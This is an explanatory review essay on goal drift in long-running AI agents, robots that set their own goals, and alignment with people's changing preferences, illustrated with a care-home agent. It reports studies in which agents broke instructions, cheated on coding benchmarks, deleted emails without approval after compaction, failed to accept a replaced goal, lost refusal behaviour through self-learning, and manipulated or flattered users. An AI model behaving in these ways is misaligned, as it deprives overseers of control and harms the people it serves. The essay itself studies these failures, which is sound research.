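The hierarchy test, which checks whether a model puts the system prompt ahead of the user, was a poor predictor of resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B was better than Gemini and Claude at putting the system prompt first, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. Gemini with thinking usually sided with the user in the hierarchy test but still resisted drift better than Qwen did. A care home could therefore not rely on a quick test of whom its agent obeys to predict how it will behave after months of work.

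Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure from deaths and administration messages to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the number of wrongly ordered pairs of patients divided by the largest possible number. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs can be wrong, so a queue with one uninsured patient at the front and the other at the end scores 2/4, or 0.5. Most newer models followed the rule, and after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The choices were simpler than in the fund, which may be why models recovered better. A low drift score is not always desirable, since many people would want an agent to object to that rule.

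An agent that resists drift in one setting may still drift in another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row. GPT-5 mini, which had stayed steady in the fund, was told to favour speed over repeated security checks in payment software, but comments in the code contained arguments for the checks. By the ninth task, it broke its instruction in every run. When the instruction favoured the checks and the comments contained arguments for speed, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards security or privacy in some tests, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

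Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more easily towards values that training strongly instilled in them. The evidence is good for these three models, but some of the comments were written as notices from auditors or lawyers, and a careful employee might also have hesitated after reading one. Published tests of later models seem to be narrower, mainly checking whether agents still follow their rules after a program has condensed their records.

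### Four ways drift can build up

The best-supported explanation for goal drift is that a language model imitates its own past actions. It chooses each action by continuing the text it has been given, which includes a record of those actions. If a persuasive email leads it to make a purchase that conflicts with its goal, that purchase becomes an example for later decisions, and each further such purchase adds another.

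Arike and colleagues tested this by altering the agent's record. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, drift was mostly low, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They call this last result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

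Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in a much simpler task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they had models keep a running total and secretly replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors in the record, the more new errors the models made by turn 100. Even very large models did this, though they were almost perfect when their record was clean. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. But thinking did not fully protect Claude and Gemini in the simulated fund, perhaps because undoing a bad portfolio takes more than getting the next step right.

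An agent can also mistake a subgoal for the goal. Arike and colleagues call this intrinsification when the subgoal becomes permanent. Suppose the care agent writes handover notes so that the night staff know who is unwell, then starts to treat complete notes as the aim. It interrupts a nurse who is with a sick resident to ask about an empty box on the form, though each step from the original goal to the interruption seems reasonable.

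*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that found the actress it needed on its first search, then spent three more searches on the same film. In a team of agents, a checker kept rejecting answers that were already good enough because it prioritized its own job of admitting only certain answers over the team's task. These tasks were short, so they do not show that a subgoal would become permanent. The goal-switching tests come closer to showing this, but imitation could explain their results just as well.

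Summaries also cause goals to drift. When a record nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the harness usually has a model write a summary and discards the original, a step known as compaction. Suppose a resident has asked the care agent to tell her son each morning how she slept, but to leave out the bad nights. A summary might reduce this to "sends her son a sleep report each morning". Because the summary leaves out the restriction, the agent will tell him about the next bad night, even though it never decided to go against her wishes.

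In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured this loss in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. No model broke a rule while it was in their context, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time on average. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped it. The quality of the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke organisational rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek-V4's. Compaction weakened rules specific to one organisation far more than safety norms that models also learn in training. In a care home, this would put the wishes of individual residents most at risk.

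*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 rules and the tenth was missing 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the features users had asked for, but about 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone. If each summary independently lost 37% of such instructions, about one in ten would remain after five summaries.

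Not every violation is caused by a lost rule. Salle and colleagues saw agents begin to cheat before the first compaction, so forgetting cannot have started it. A summary can also mislead even when it leaves nothing out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text, which can change what seems settled and how cautious an agent should be. When an agent summarises its summaries for months, small distortions can add up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic drift and analyses the risk, but does not measure it.

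Finally, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from its own results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases and customers' ratings. It behaved well for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with success. By round 60 its behaviour had worsened sharply, though nobody had attacked it or given it a new goal. The shopping agent described by Ding and colleagues, which comes to skip confirmations, would go wrong in a similar way, but more gradually.

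A coding agent showed a similar effect after distilling strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Shao and colleagues found that models that retrain on data they generate also become less safe, in their case gradually, even when the data contain nothing openly harmful. This is drift in a broad sense, since developers wanted the models to refuse harmful requests, but refusing was not the task the models were working on.

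### How well the remedies work

Clear prompts are the easiest remedy. In Arike and colleagues' tests, telling the agent that it had one goal and should ignore the other reduced drift under pressure for every model. But this was not enough when agents had to switch goals, and an explicit prompt did not stop newer models from inheriting drift. Prompting also depends on someone being able to state the goal completely, and on the goal not needing to change.

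The evidence is much better for rules lost in summaries. Chen kept the rules outside the summary and showed them to the agent again after each compaction. Violations returned to 0% in all seven models, and this added only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also found no violations when summaries kept the limits on what an agent may do, compared with 87% when summaries omitted those limits.

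In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until the user agreed. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 afterwards. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced this only to 13. In one session the compaction summary had described the task itself as deleting emails, and when that happens a repeated rule conflicts with the summary. Wang and colleagues also built a separate program to extract and store rules, which kept over 90% of them. A stored rule should also include the condition under which it stops applying, or the agent will keep following it after the user has changed her mind.

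Removing the old record stops an agent from imitating its own past behavior. Sinha and colleagues found that this reduced the effect of past errors in non-thinking models, while asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Clearing the record works for a task like keeping a running total, but a care agent that forgot its history would also forget the residents. Keeping facts and promises while discarding the log of routine actions would make more sense, although Sinha and colleagues did not test that.

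Another option is to have a second agent watch the first. Shen and colleagues trained a supervisor to step in when a search agent strayed from its task. With about one intervention per question, the average score on seven sets of questions rose from 42.7 to 49.4. An untrained supervisor added less than two points, and it made results worse in a team of agents. The experiment used small models and measured correct answers, which are only an indirect sign that an agent has kept to its goal.

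Remedies for harmful self-learning have only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training for a model that had retrained itself raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reports a much larger effect. Condensing old records, routing work to stable agents, and showing agents examples of their early behaviour together reduced drift by 81.5%. But this figure comes from a simulation of how agents might drift, so it depends on what Rath built into the simulation. Lam and colleagues propose checking each new memory for consistency before an agent stores it, which seems sensible but is also untested.

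### Could an agent be too resistant to drift?

Menon and colleagues object that preventing goal drift may also make an agent harder to correct, and that an agent with a bad goal will pursue it more effectively if it never drifts. At present, an agent that set out to deceive people might lose track of its plan over a long task. Arike and colleagues likewise warn that scheming becomes more dangerous as models get better at holding on to a goal.

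The goal-reversal test suggests that an agent can both resist drift and accept a new goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini resisted drift best, and both accepted a new goal as soon as the researchers rewrote the prompt. Qwen3-235B drifted readily and then failed to accept the new goal. Imitation explains both failures, because a model that imitates its own earlier actions will repeat its mistakes and keep pursuing a goal its principal has replaced. For such a model, reducing drift should make correction easier.

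In that test, however, the goal came from a prompt, and the models had no evident reason to defend it. They might defend a goal acquired in training. Saebo and colleagues' agents departed from their instructions most readily when the instructions conflicted with values the agents already held, and strengthening those values would not have made the agents more obedient. A care agent should always be ready to act on what the residents and staff currently want, including an instruction to stop. If developers instead fix one particular goal, such as getting every resident to walk to breakfast, the agent may follow it perfectly and still do the wrong thing when a resident can no longer walk.

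## Agents that set their own goals

Developers cannot list in advance every goal a care robot will need over several years. A resident may lose the use of her right hand after a stroke, or the home may buy cups with lids that the robot has never gripped. Staff can give the robot new instructions, but following them may require a skill that takes weeks to learn. A robot that had already taught itself to handle many kinds of cup could help the resident straight away.

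Researchers use the term open-ended learning for agents that keep meeting new tasks and learning to solve them throughout their lives. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found that many papers used the term but few defined it. Under the minimal definition they propose, a process is open-ended if it never stops producing things, such as goals or skills, that an observer would consider new. The definition does not require the new things to be useful.

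An agent without instructions can choose what to try through intrinsic motivation, an internal signal that rewards learning for its own sake. The signal may reward novelty, surprise, or growing competence. Suppose the care robot knocks over an empty cup, which rolls to the wall. The robot did not predict this, so it stores "cup against the wall" as a goal and practises. If its success rate rises from 20% to 50% in the first hour, a competence signal might give it a reward of 0.3. Once an hour's practice raises the rate only from 95% to 96%, the reward is 0.01 and the robot moves on to something else. Researchers call an agent autotelic if it discovers goals by exploring, as this robot did.

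### The autonomy-alignment problem

A care-home robot wastes its time if it practises rolling cups against walls. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) traces this waste to what open-ended learners try to maximise. In one common set-up, the robot first explores without any task, and is then scored on its average performance across tasks it did not know about. Since any task might come up, the robot has reason to learn a little of everything. If it has 100 hours to practise and could learn 200 things, each gets half an hour. If it knew that only 20 of them could matter to residents, it could spend five hours on each.

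Exploration can also do harm, for example if the robot practises with a full cup of tea. Baldassarre and colleagues define the autonomy-alignment problem as how to build a robot that does what people want and avoids what they forbid, but also uses its remaining freedom to learn things that will help people later. They study the problem in open-ended robots because these are the most likely to depart from what people want.

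### From a human purpose to a robot's goal

Their solution is to give the robot purposes, which are what people want it to learn, do or avoid in any setting. "Residents have a drink within reach" is a purpose, whereas "the blue mug is on the table in room 4" is a goal, because it applies to only one room. A chain of definitions connects purposes to goals.

The chain starts with how a person judges outcomes. She has an encoding space E, whose dimensions are the features she cares about, and a utility function u that gives each point e in that space a value. Her purpose is the set of points whose value is not zero:

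P = {e ∈ E : u(e) ≠ 0}

Suppose a nurse cares about how far a cup is from the resident's good hand and how full it is. The value u is the fraction of the cup that is full if the cup is within half a metre of that hand, and 0 otherwise. A half-full cup 30 centimetres away has a value of 0.5, and a full cup across the room has a value of 0. Outcomes to avoid have negative values, so they also belong to P.

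In any particular setting, the purpose becomes a goal. The nurse's goal is the set of observations q that match her purpose:

G = {q : f(q) ∈ P}

Here f maps what she sees to distance and fullness. She might see a mug on the bedside table or, in the garden, a bottle in the wheelchair's holder. The state-goal is the set of physical arrangements in which she would see these things.

The robot has purposes of two kinds. Needs are purposes that its designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, and they have the same definition as human purposes. Missions are purposes that it learns from people. A mission is the set of points m in the robot's own space that correspond to the person's purpose, and each point inherits its value from hers:

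M = {m : a(m) ∈ P}, where the value of m is u(a(m))

The alignment function a translates the robot's features into the nurse's. If the robot weighs the drink, the function converts grams into fullness, so 100 grams of tea in a cup that holds 200 grams becomes 0.5. The robot's goal in a room is then the set of camera images and sensor readings that match its mission. Baldassarre and colleagues call it triangular alignment when the nurse's goal and the robot's goal correspond to the same physical states, even though the two perceive the room differently.

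The mission then guides what the robot learns. While exploring, the robot stores any state with a value above zero as a goal and rewards itself for reaching it again. Lifting a full cup onto the bedside table has value for the mission, but rolling a cup to the wall does not, even though it may still be surprising. The robot can also use the mission to point its camera towards cups and tables, so that it finds useful goals sooner.

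### Where the steps can fail

The formula for a mission defines a correct mission but doesn't show how a robot could find it. The function a depends on features in the nurse's head, and the robot can observe only what she says and does. A designer could build the purpose in, but only if someone knows it in advance. People could show the robot examples of good outcomes, but if the mug was by the window in every example, the robot may learn to put cups near windows. The nurse and the robot could also share a purpose stated in ordinary language but interpret it differently. If the robot measures "within reach" from the chair, it will keep leaving drinks on the side of the resident's paralysed hand, where the resident cannot pick them up. A full cup there is worth 1 to the robot and 0 to the nurse.

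Even when its mission is correct, the robot has to ground it, which means turning it into goals for a particular place. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the robot identify the objects in view, check which ones the mission involves, and imagine an arrangement that would satisfy it. In the garden, the robot would have to work out that a bottle counts as a drink but a vase of water does not.

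The robot also needs the skill to reach its goals, which the framework calls competence. Sometimes people only need it to reliably reach one state that fulfils the purpose. At other times they want it to reliably reach every such state, because they will choose among them later. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time with a mug on the table, 60% with a bottle in the wheelchair and 30% with a beaker on a bed tray. If people require 80%, the robot meets the first standard with the mug but fails the second, and its average of 60% is also too low. The stricter standard suits a care home better, because someone ill in bed cannot use the mug on the table.

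Purposes also compete, so the robot needs a way to choose between them. It could choose at random, with higher-priority purposes more likely to be picked. Under the softmax rule, each purpose's chance is proportional to e, about 2.72, raised to the power of its priority. If delivering drinks has priority 2, recharging 1 and practising new grips 0, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a safety purpose with priority 5 were added, the robot would still choose drinks about one time in 20, so this would be a poor way to protect people from scalding. Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a strict hierarchy, in which safety has to reach a set level before the robot pursues any other purpose. That seems right for hot tea, although the robot will never deliver a cup if the required level is too high.

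An imaginary scenario in their paper shows how hard it is to state a purpose completely. A robot has a need for smiles and a need for power, and its user gives it the mission of visiting people during the day, worth 1 per visit. The robot also visits people at night, when they are asleep, because nothing in the mission discourages it. The user then adds a value of −10 for night visits and up to 1 for recharging at night. A robot that wakes someone and then recharges now scores −10 + 1 = −9. The correction works, but only because the user noticed the night visits. It also allows exceptions, which an absolute ban would not. If staff later give a value of 12 to answering a resident who calls for water, a night visit to her scores 12 − 10 = 2, so the robot goes.

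For simplicity, the framework covers only purposes that describe an end state, and leaves out those that involve keeping something true over time. This is a serious gap for care work because needs recur. For example, after the resident drinks her tea, she will later need another cup.

Researchers have built parts of the framework. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), a user states a purpose aloud, a language model picks out the relevant objects in the scene, and the robot focuses its exploration on them. It learned more in a limited time than undirected open-ended learners did, but this has not yet been shown on a physical robot. *From Language to Drives* (2026) reports tests in simulation and on a physical robot. Its system refines a purpose through dialogue, turns it into a mission, and gives the mission a drive, which is a number representing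 how urgent the purpose currently is. For the drinks, this number could rise as the cup empties, which would help with the gap over keeping things true. These results suggest that a stated purpose can guide what a robot learns. It is unclear whether the robot's mission would still match the purpose after several years, particularly if the resident's wishes change.

### Goals that keep one another in check

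A robot with a single purpose might pursue it to absurd lengths, for example by waking residents every hour to make them drink. Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, observes that people rarely behave like this and proposes copying how they balance their goals. Designers would specify only a few general goals, which would serve people's welfare and would sometimes conflict. The agent would develop more concrete subgoals through exploration. For each goal, a feedback loop would compare the current state with the desired one and act to close the gap. The agent would prefer actions that serve several goals at once, such as bringing tea when a resident's friend visits, and would look for an alternative when an action was blocked.

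The most unusual part of the design is goal fatigue. The agent suppresses its other goals to concentrate on one, but the suppression weakens with time, even if the work is going well. Muraven gives no formula for this, but suppose the robot's goal of topping up drinks has a strength of 10, and its goal of leaving residents in peace has a strength of 6 that grows by 1 for each hour the robot neglects it. After four hours the two goals are equally strong, and soon afterwards the robot stops its rounds.

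Muraven expects this competition to correct a badly specified goal in the long run. That seems too hopeful, because fatigue limits how long the agent spends on a bad goal but doesn't improve the goal. A robot that counts glasses delivered, and leaves them outside residents' doors, would still leave them there, but in shorter bursts. Fatigue could also interrupt a task that must not stop, such as steadying someone trying to stand up. Muraven would let important goals override fatigue for a time, but designers would then have to decide which goals are important enough, and they could get that wrong too.

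The proposal assumes that evolution and upbringing have made human self-regulation a good model to copy. But Muraven notes that people who lose their balance get treatment, so some of the stability comes from other people, and a robot would need an equivalent. Muraven did not build or test the design. The nearest evidence is a 2023 experiment by Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, which Shkolnikov cites in support of a different proposal. They divided an agent into subagents, each responsible for one bodily need, and it coped well with changing surroundings and a growing number of conflicting needs. This result supports the idea that competing goals can keep an agent stable, but the needs were all the agent's own, and a stable agent can still neglect the people around it.

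### A drive separate from reasoning

In Shkolnikov's artificial id, the part of the agent that adapts, called the drive, has no stated goal. It determines whether the agent's current behaviour should continue, stop or change, and a language model then works out how to carry the behaviour out. The drive learns from which behaviours last.

Shkolnikov tested only the drive, in a simulated Petri dish. A controller with at most 20 adjustable numbers helps steer a body with food somewhere nearby. Each controller has a limited lifespan, which runs down 20 times more slowly near the food. When a controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over its body. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that stay near it last longer and leave more copies.

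In the first of three simulated worlds, a rough guidance signal already pushed the body towards the food. The controllers that spread added a constant backward push, which held the body just inside the feeding area. They did not use their sensors, although a hand-built controller that used them performed better. Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so that a constant push could keep the body near the food at most 40.5% of the time. The controllers came to rely on their food sensor and stayed near the food 68% to 86% of the time in three runs, compared with 67% for the hand-built controller.

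In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that could still change recovered to above 40.5% in every run. When the food moved to a different source, the changing populations spent 54% to 80% of their time near it, compared with 17% to 43% for the fixed ones.

The experiment shows that useful behaviour can arise, and adjust to change, without a stated goal. The first world also shows the danger, because the process kept whatever lasted, including a trick its designer had not expected. If residents' thanks sustained the behaviour of an agent in a care home, for example, the agent might start bringing half-cups of tea, because two half-cups would earn twice as many thanks as one full cup.

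Shkolnikov assumes that designers can match what sustains the drive to what is good for users. Permissions and hard limits would stay outside the drive, so that it could not extend its own authority. The experiment tested neither idea and did not involve a language model. It demonstrated two of the nine risks that Shkolnikov lists: unintended strategies and changes of behaviour during operation. The mechanism also implies a third risk, that the drive might weaken a safety constraint because breaking it helps behaviour last, but this risk and the other six remain untested.

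### Accepting some misalignment

None of these designs guarantees that an agent's own goals will suit people, and van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that no design could. Two of these researchers, Duro and Santucci, also worked on the purpose framework, so the argument comes partly from people who are trying to build robots that set their own goals.

Van Lier and colleagues consider two ways to align an agent completely. The first is to build a genuine moral agent, but nobody knows how, and an autonomous moral agent might not share our values anyway. The second is to give a robot a set of values to follow, which requires someone with the authority to choose them. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, and a long one contains conflicts. People's values also change, and the robot may not be able to represent them with all their exceptions.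 Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice. Their reasons support the weaker claim that it is very hard and that nobody could be sure of having achieved it, which is enough for their practical advice.

That advice is to ask when the risk left after all reasonable precautions is acceptable. It compares the robot to a playground, where designers keep the heights low and the ground soft because children will sometimes fall. The remaining risk has to be limited, which depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it could affect. It also has to be justified, considering who bears it and who had the power to accept it. The judgement has to stay open to revision.

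Serving lukewarm tea in cups with lids would limit the harm from the drinks robot's spills. If residents with tremors suffer most of the spills while the home saves on staff, even a small risk may be unjustified. The home should reassess the risk when someone with dementia moves in.

Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing such robots in four stages. First, developers make the robot reliable and give it an appearance that doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. A group of experts then decides where it may work and what it may do there. Next, an organisation such as a hospital tries it out gradually and works out which learned behaviours are acceptable to everyone affected. Those behaviours set the limits on what the robot may learn in the last stage, when private users get it. For private use, they suggest rules like those for pets, with licences for riskier robots and a team that can remove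 dangerous ones.

The problem of authority arises again because someone has to choose the experts, and residents may disagree about what is acceptable. The stages don't remove that disagreement, but they reveal it while the robot is in only a few places and people can still withdraw it. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and whether the scheme suits language-model agents without a robot body.

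### The case for no self-set goals

Another response is to avoid the risk by giving agents no goals of their own. Two papers whose titles suggest this argue only against full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define full autonomy as the ability to write and run new code beyond limits set in advance. This differs from setting goals, since an agent could write such code in pursuit of a goal its user chose, and a robot running only fixed code could set itself the goal of lifting cups. Their general argument does apply to self-set goals, because they find that risks to people grow as users give up more control. But they also find that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, and they favour systems over which people keep some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) gathers 15 pieces of evidence of misaligned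 values and other risks. It also calls for responsible human oversight but accepts partial autonomy.

The case for a complete ban has to rest on other arguments. Most robots do a particular job, and van Lier and colleagues themselves describe the highest level of open-ended learning as far from what applied robotics needs. Nobody has checked the goals that an agent sets for itself. Tests for drift also compare an agent's behaviour with an assigned goal, so if a robot sets its own goals, staff may be unable to tell whether it has drifted or learned something useful.

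A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science argues that setting new goals is a big part of intelligence, and that a truly intelligent system should recognise when changes in the world call for different goals. It suggests that more intelligence may inevitably bring more autonomy. That is a conjecture, and even if it is true, being able to form a goal does not entitle an agent to act on it without asking.

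A complete ban would also be hard to apply, because a robot that has to bring a drink must form the subgoal of finding a cup, and subgoals can turn into goals in their own right. It seems more practical to restrict where an agent may pursue goals it has set itself. The care robot could practise with unfamiliar cups at night in an empty kitchen, using cold water, and staff could check what it had learned before letting it hand a drink to a resident.

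## Serving people whose preferences change

People's preferences change, but most methods for aligning AI treat them as a fixed target. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two forms of this assumption. Developers train a model towards one set of values, and a personalised assistant then tries to satisfy its current estimate of a user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that adolescents care more about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people care more about close relationships and emotional stability. Some changes are much faster. Hunger alters how patient people are, and after choosing between options, people often come to like the one they chose more and the one they rejected less.

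An agent can handle some changes in preferences by updating its estimates of what people want. If a resident stops liking tea, the care agent can bring her coffee. But updating is not enough when the agent can influence what she wants, because it could then satisfy her by getting her to want what it does instead of doing what she wants.

### Ten evenings

Suppose the care agent is planning a resident's next ten evenings. Each evening, it can take her to the lounge, where she has company, or put the television on in her room. She now values an evening of company at 1 and an evening of television at 0. A single evening of television would permanently change her tastes, so that she valued television at 3 and company at 0.

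Ten evenings of company score 10 by her initial preferences, her preferences at the time or her final preferences, because company doesn't change them. Ten evenings of television score 0 by her initial preferences. They score 27 by her preferences at the time, because the first evening scores 0 and the other nine score 3 each. They score 30 by her final preferences, because every evening then scores 3, including the first, which she did not enjoy.

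An agent that serves her initial preferences therefore chooses company, and one that serves her preferences at the time or at the end chooses television. More information would not help the agent decide which preferences to serve, because it already knows exactly what she will want under each plan. Deferring to her, as in the off-switch game, would not help either, because her answer would change after one evening of television.

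### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of such cases. The standard model of step-by-step decisions in AI, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her values, beliefs and moods. When the agent takes action a, the world s and the person θ can both change, with probability

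T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function. If R(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone in cognitive state θ, leaving out the state of the world for brevity, the three scores in the evening example are:

- real-time reward: the sum of R(aₜ; θₜ) over all evenings t
- initial reward: the sum of R(aₜ; θ₀)
- final reward: the sum of R(aₜ; θ_end)

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The evening example is ambiguous, because company is best by her old preferences and television by her new ones.

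Engineers can't avoid the problem by making θ part of the state and writing one reward function that depends on it, because they would still have to decide whether the first evening of television counts as 0 or as 3. The most natural choice is to use the θ she has that evening, which is the real-time standard again.

### Eight standards and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table applies them to the evening example, assuming that if the agent did nothing, the resident would go to the lounge as she always has.

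| Standard | Preferences that count | Agent's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds each evening | Television, 27 to 10 | Rewards giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Television, 30 to 10 | Ignores any objection she had beforehand |
| Initial reward | Those she holds at the start | Company, 10 to 0 | Can lock in tastes she has good reason to outgrow |
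| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | Company, 10 to 0 | Gives up on helping her change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds each evening, but the agent may not affect how they develop | Company, since television is ruled out | Often leaves the agent little it may do |
| Myopic reward | Tonight's, ignoring later evenings | Company, 1 to 0 each evening | Misses harm that comes later |
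| Privileged reward | A set that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Company | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that meet this requirement, it selects one that no other can improve on under some sets of preferences without doing worse under others.

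Five of the standards favour company here, but some would favour television if the details were different. If the agent had arrived after her first evening of television, her "initial" preferences would favour television, and the agent would keep putting it on even if a friend later revived her taste for company. Similarly, if a visiting grandson switches the television on once, a myopic agent compares 3 with 0 the next evening and leaves it on from then on.

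Serving someone's initial preferences can also change him. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An agent that serves his ambition urges him to write. He becomes a poet and is unhappy, but the agent keeps encouraging him because it still judges success by his original preferences.

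ParetoUD seems the safest of the eight, but it depends heavily on what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose the resident would otherwise sit alone in her room, which is worth 0 by both sets of preferences. Ten evenings of television now pass the test, and so do ten evenings of company or any mixture of the two. The standard therefore gives the agent no reason to leave her tastes alone.

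Another possibility is to count both sets of preferences by taking a weighted average across a person's selves, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes. If her original preferences have weight w, company scores 10w and television scores 30(1 − w), so company scores higher only if w is above 0.75. The example gives no basis for choosing w. Adding the scores also assumes that a 3 from her later self means three times as much as a 1 from her earlier self, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

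The agent's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over H evenings, constant television has a real-time score of 3(H − 1) and constant company scores H. An agent that plans one evening ahead chooses company, but one that plans two or more ahead chooses television. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change between them. If the person's average reward would be higher after the change than without it, an agent that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is a problem for agents meant to plan over months. But shorter horizons are not always safer. A news service that plans only one click ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take into account the readers that clickbait will disappoint.

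No formula based on these numbers could always give the right answer. Suppose the resident is introduced to a choir instead of the television. She expects nothing from it, goes once, and from then on values singing at 3 and her old evenings at 0. The numbers are the same, but many people who objected to the television would be pleased about the choir. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an assistant that could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist and an AI trainer that could nudge a tired woman into exercising. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so any standard that uses only that structure must treat them alike.

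Developers already use some of these standards without deliberately choosing them. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles using final reward, which favours answers that win the rater over, whether by being good or by flattery. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit influence people would object to or make the agent too cautious to be useful. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

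### What else an agent could serve

The simplest alternative to a formula is to serve whatever the person wants now. This respects her as she is, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing what she will want tomorrow. An agent could instead serve her informed wants, meaning what she would want if she knew more or had thought longer. It could also serve her wants about her own wants, such as a wish not to act on her desire for a cigarette. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such wants central to his account of free will in 1971.

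Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should be the target of alignment only for narrow tasks. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone, but it can be out of date or unacceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an agent with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what someone values and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets that person's values develop through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them.

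They add that developers partly do this already. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or true, rather than whether they would personally like to receive it.

These proposals would guide an assistant differently if it stayed with a family while their daughter grew from seven to twenty. If it serves her present wants, it will supply cartoons for as long as she asks for them and do little to widen her interests. Serving the wants she would have if she were better informed is not much better, because information alone would not give a seven-year-old a twenty-year-old's interest in politics. Her values will change, and neither set is a corrected version of the other. She may want to become like an older cousin, but that wish may not last either. The standards of a good tutor fit best, since tutors introduce children to things they don't yet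 care about. But people disagree about how far a tutor should steer a child, so someone still has to decide what the role allows.

Dementia raises the opposite problem, because many people trust the earlier self more. Doctors generally defer to patients who have the mental capacity to decide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. A patient who expects to lose that capacity can leave instructions in an advance directive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and asked readers to imagine that she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Doctors who followed the directive would let her die, even though, as far as anyone can tell, she would now prefer to be treated.

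Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, reports that when a dementia patient's advance directive conflicts with what the patient wants now, most philosophers who write about the question side with the directive, while clinical practice gives weight to the patient's current wants. Walsh argues that the philosophers' view is inadequate. Asking what the patient would want if informed does not settle the dispute, because if "informed" means "without the dementia", the answer is simply what the patient wanted earlier.

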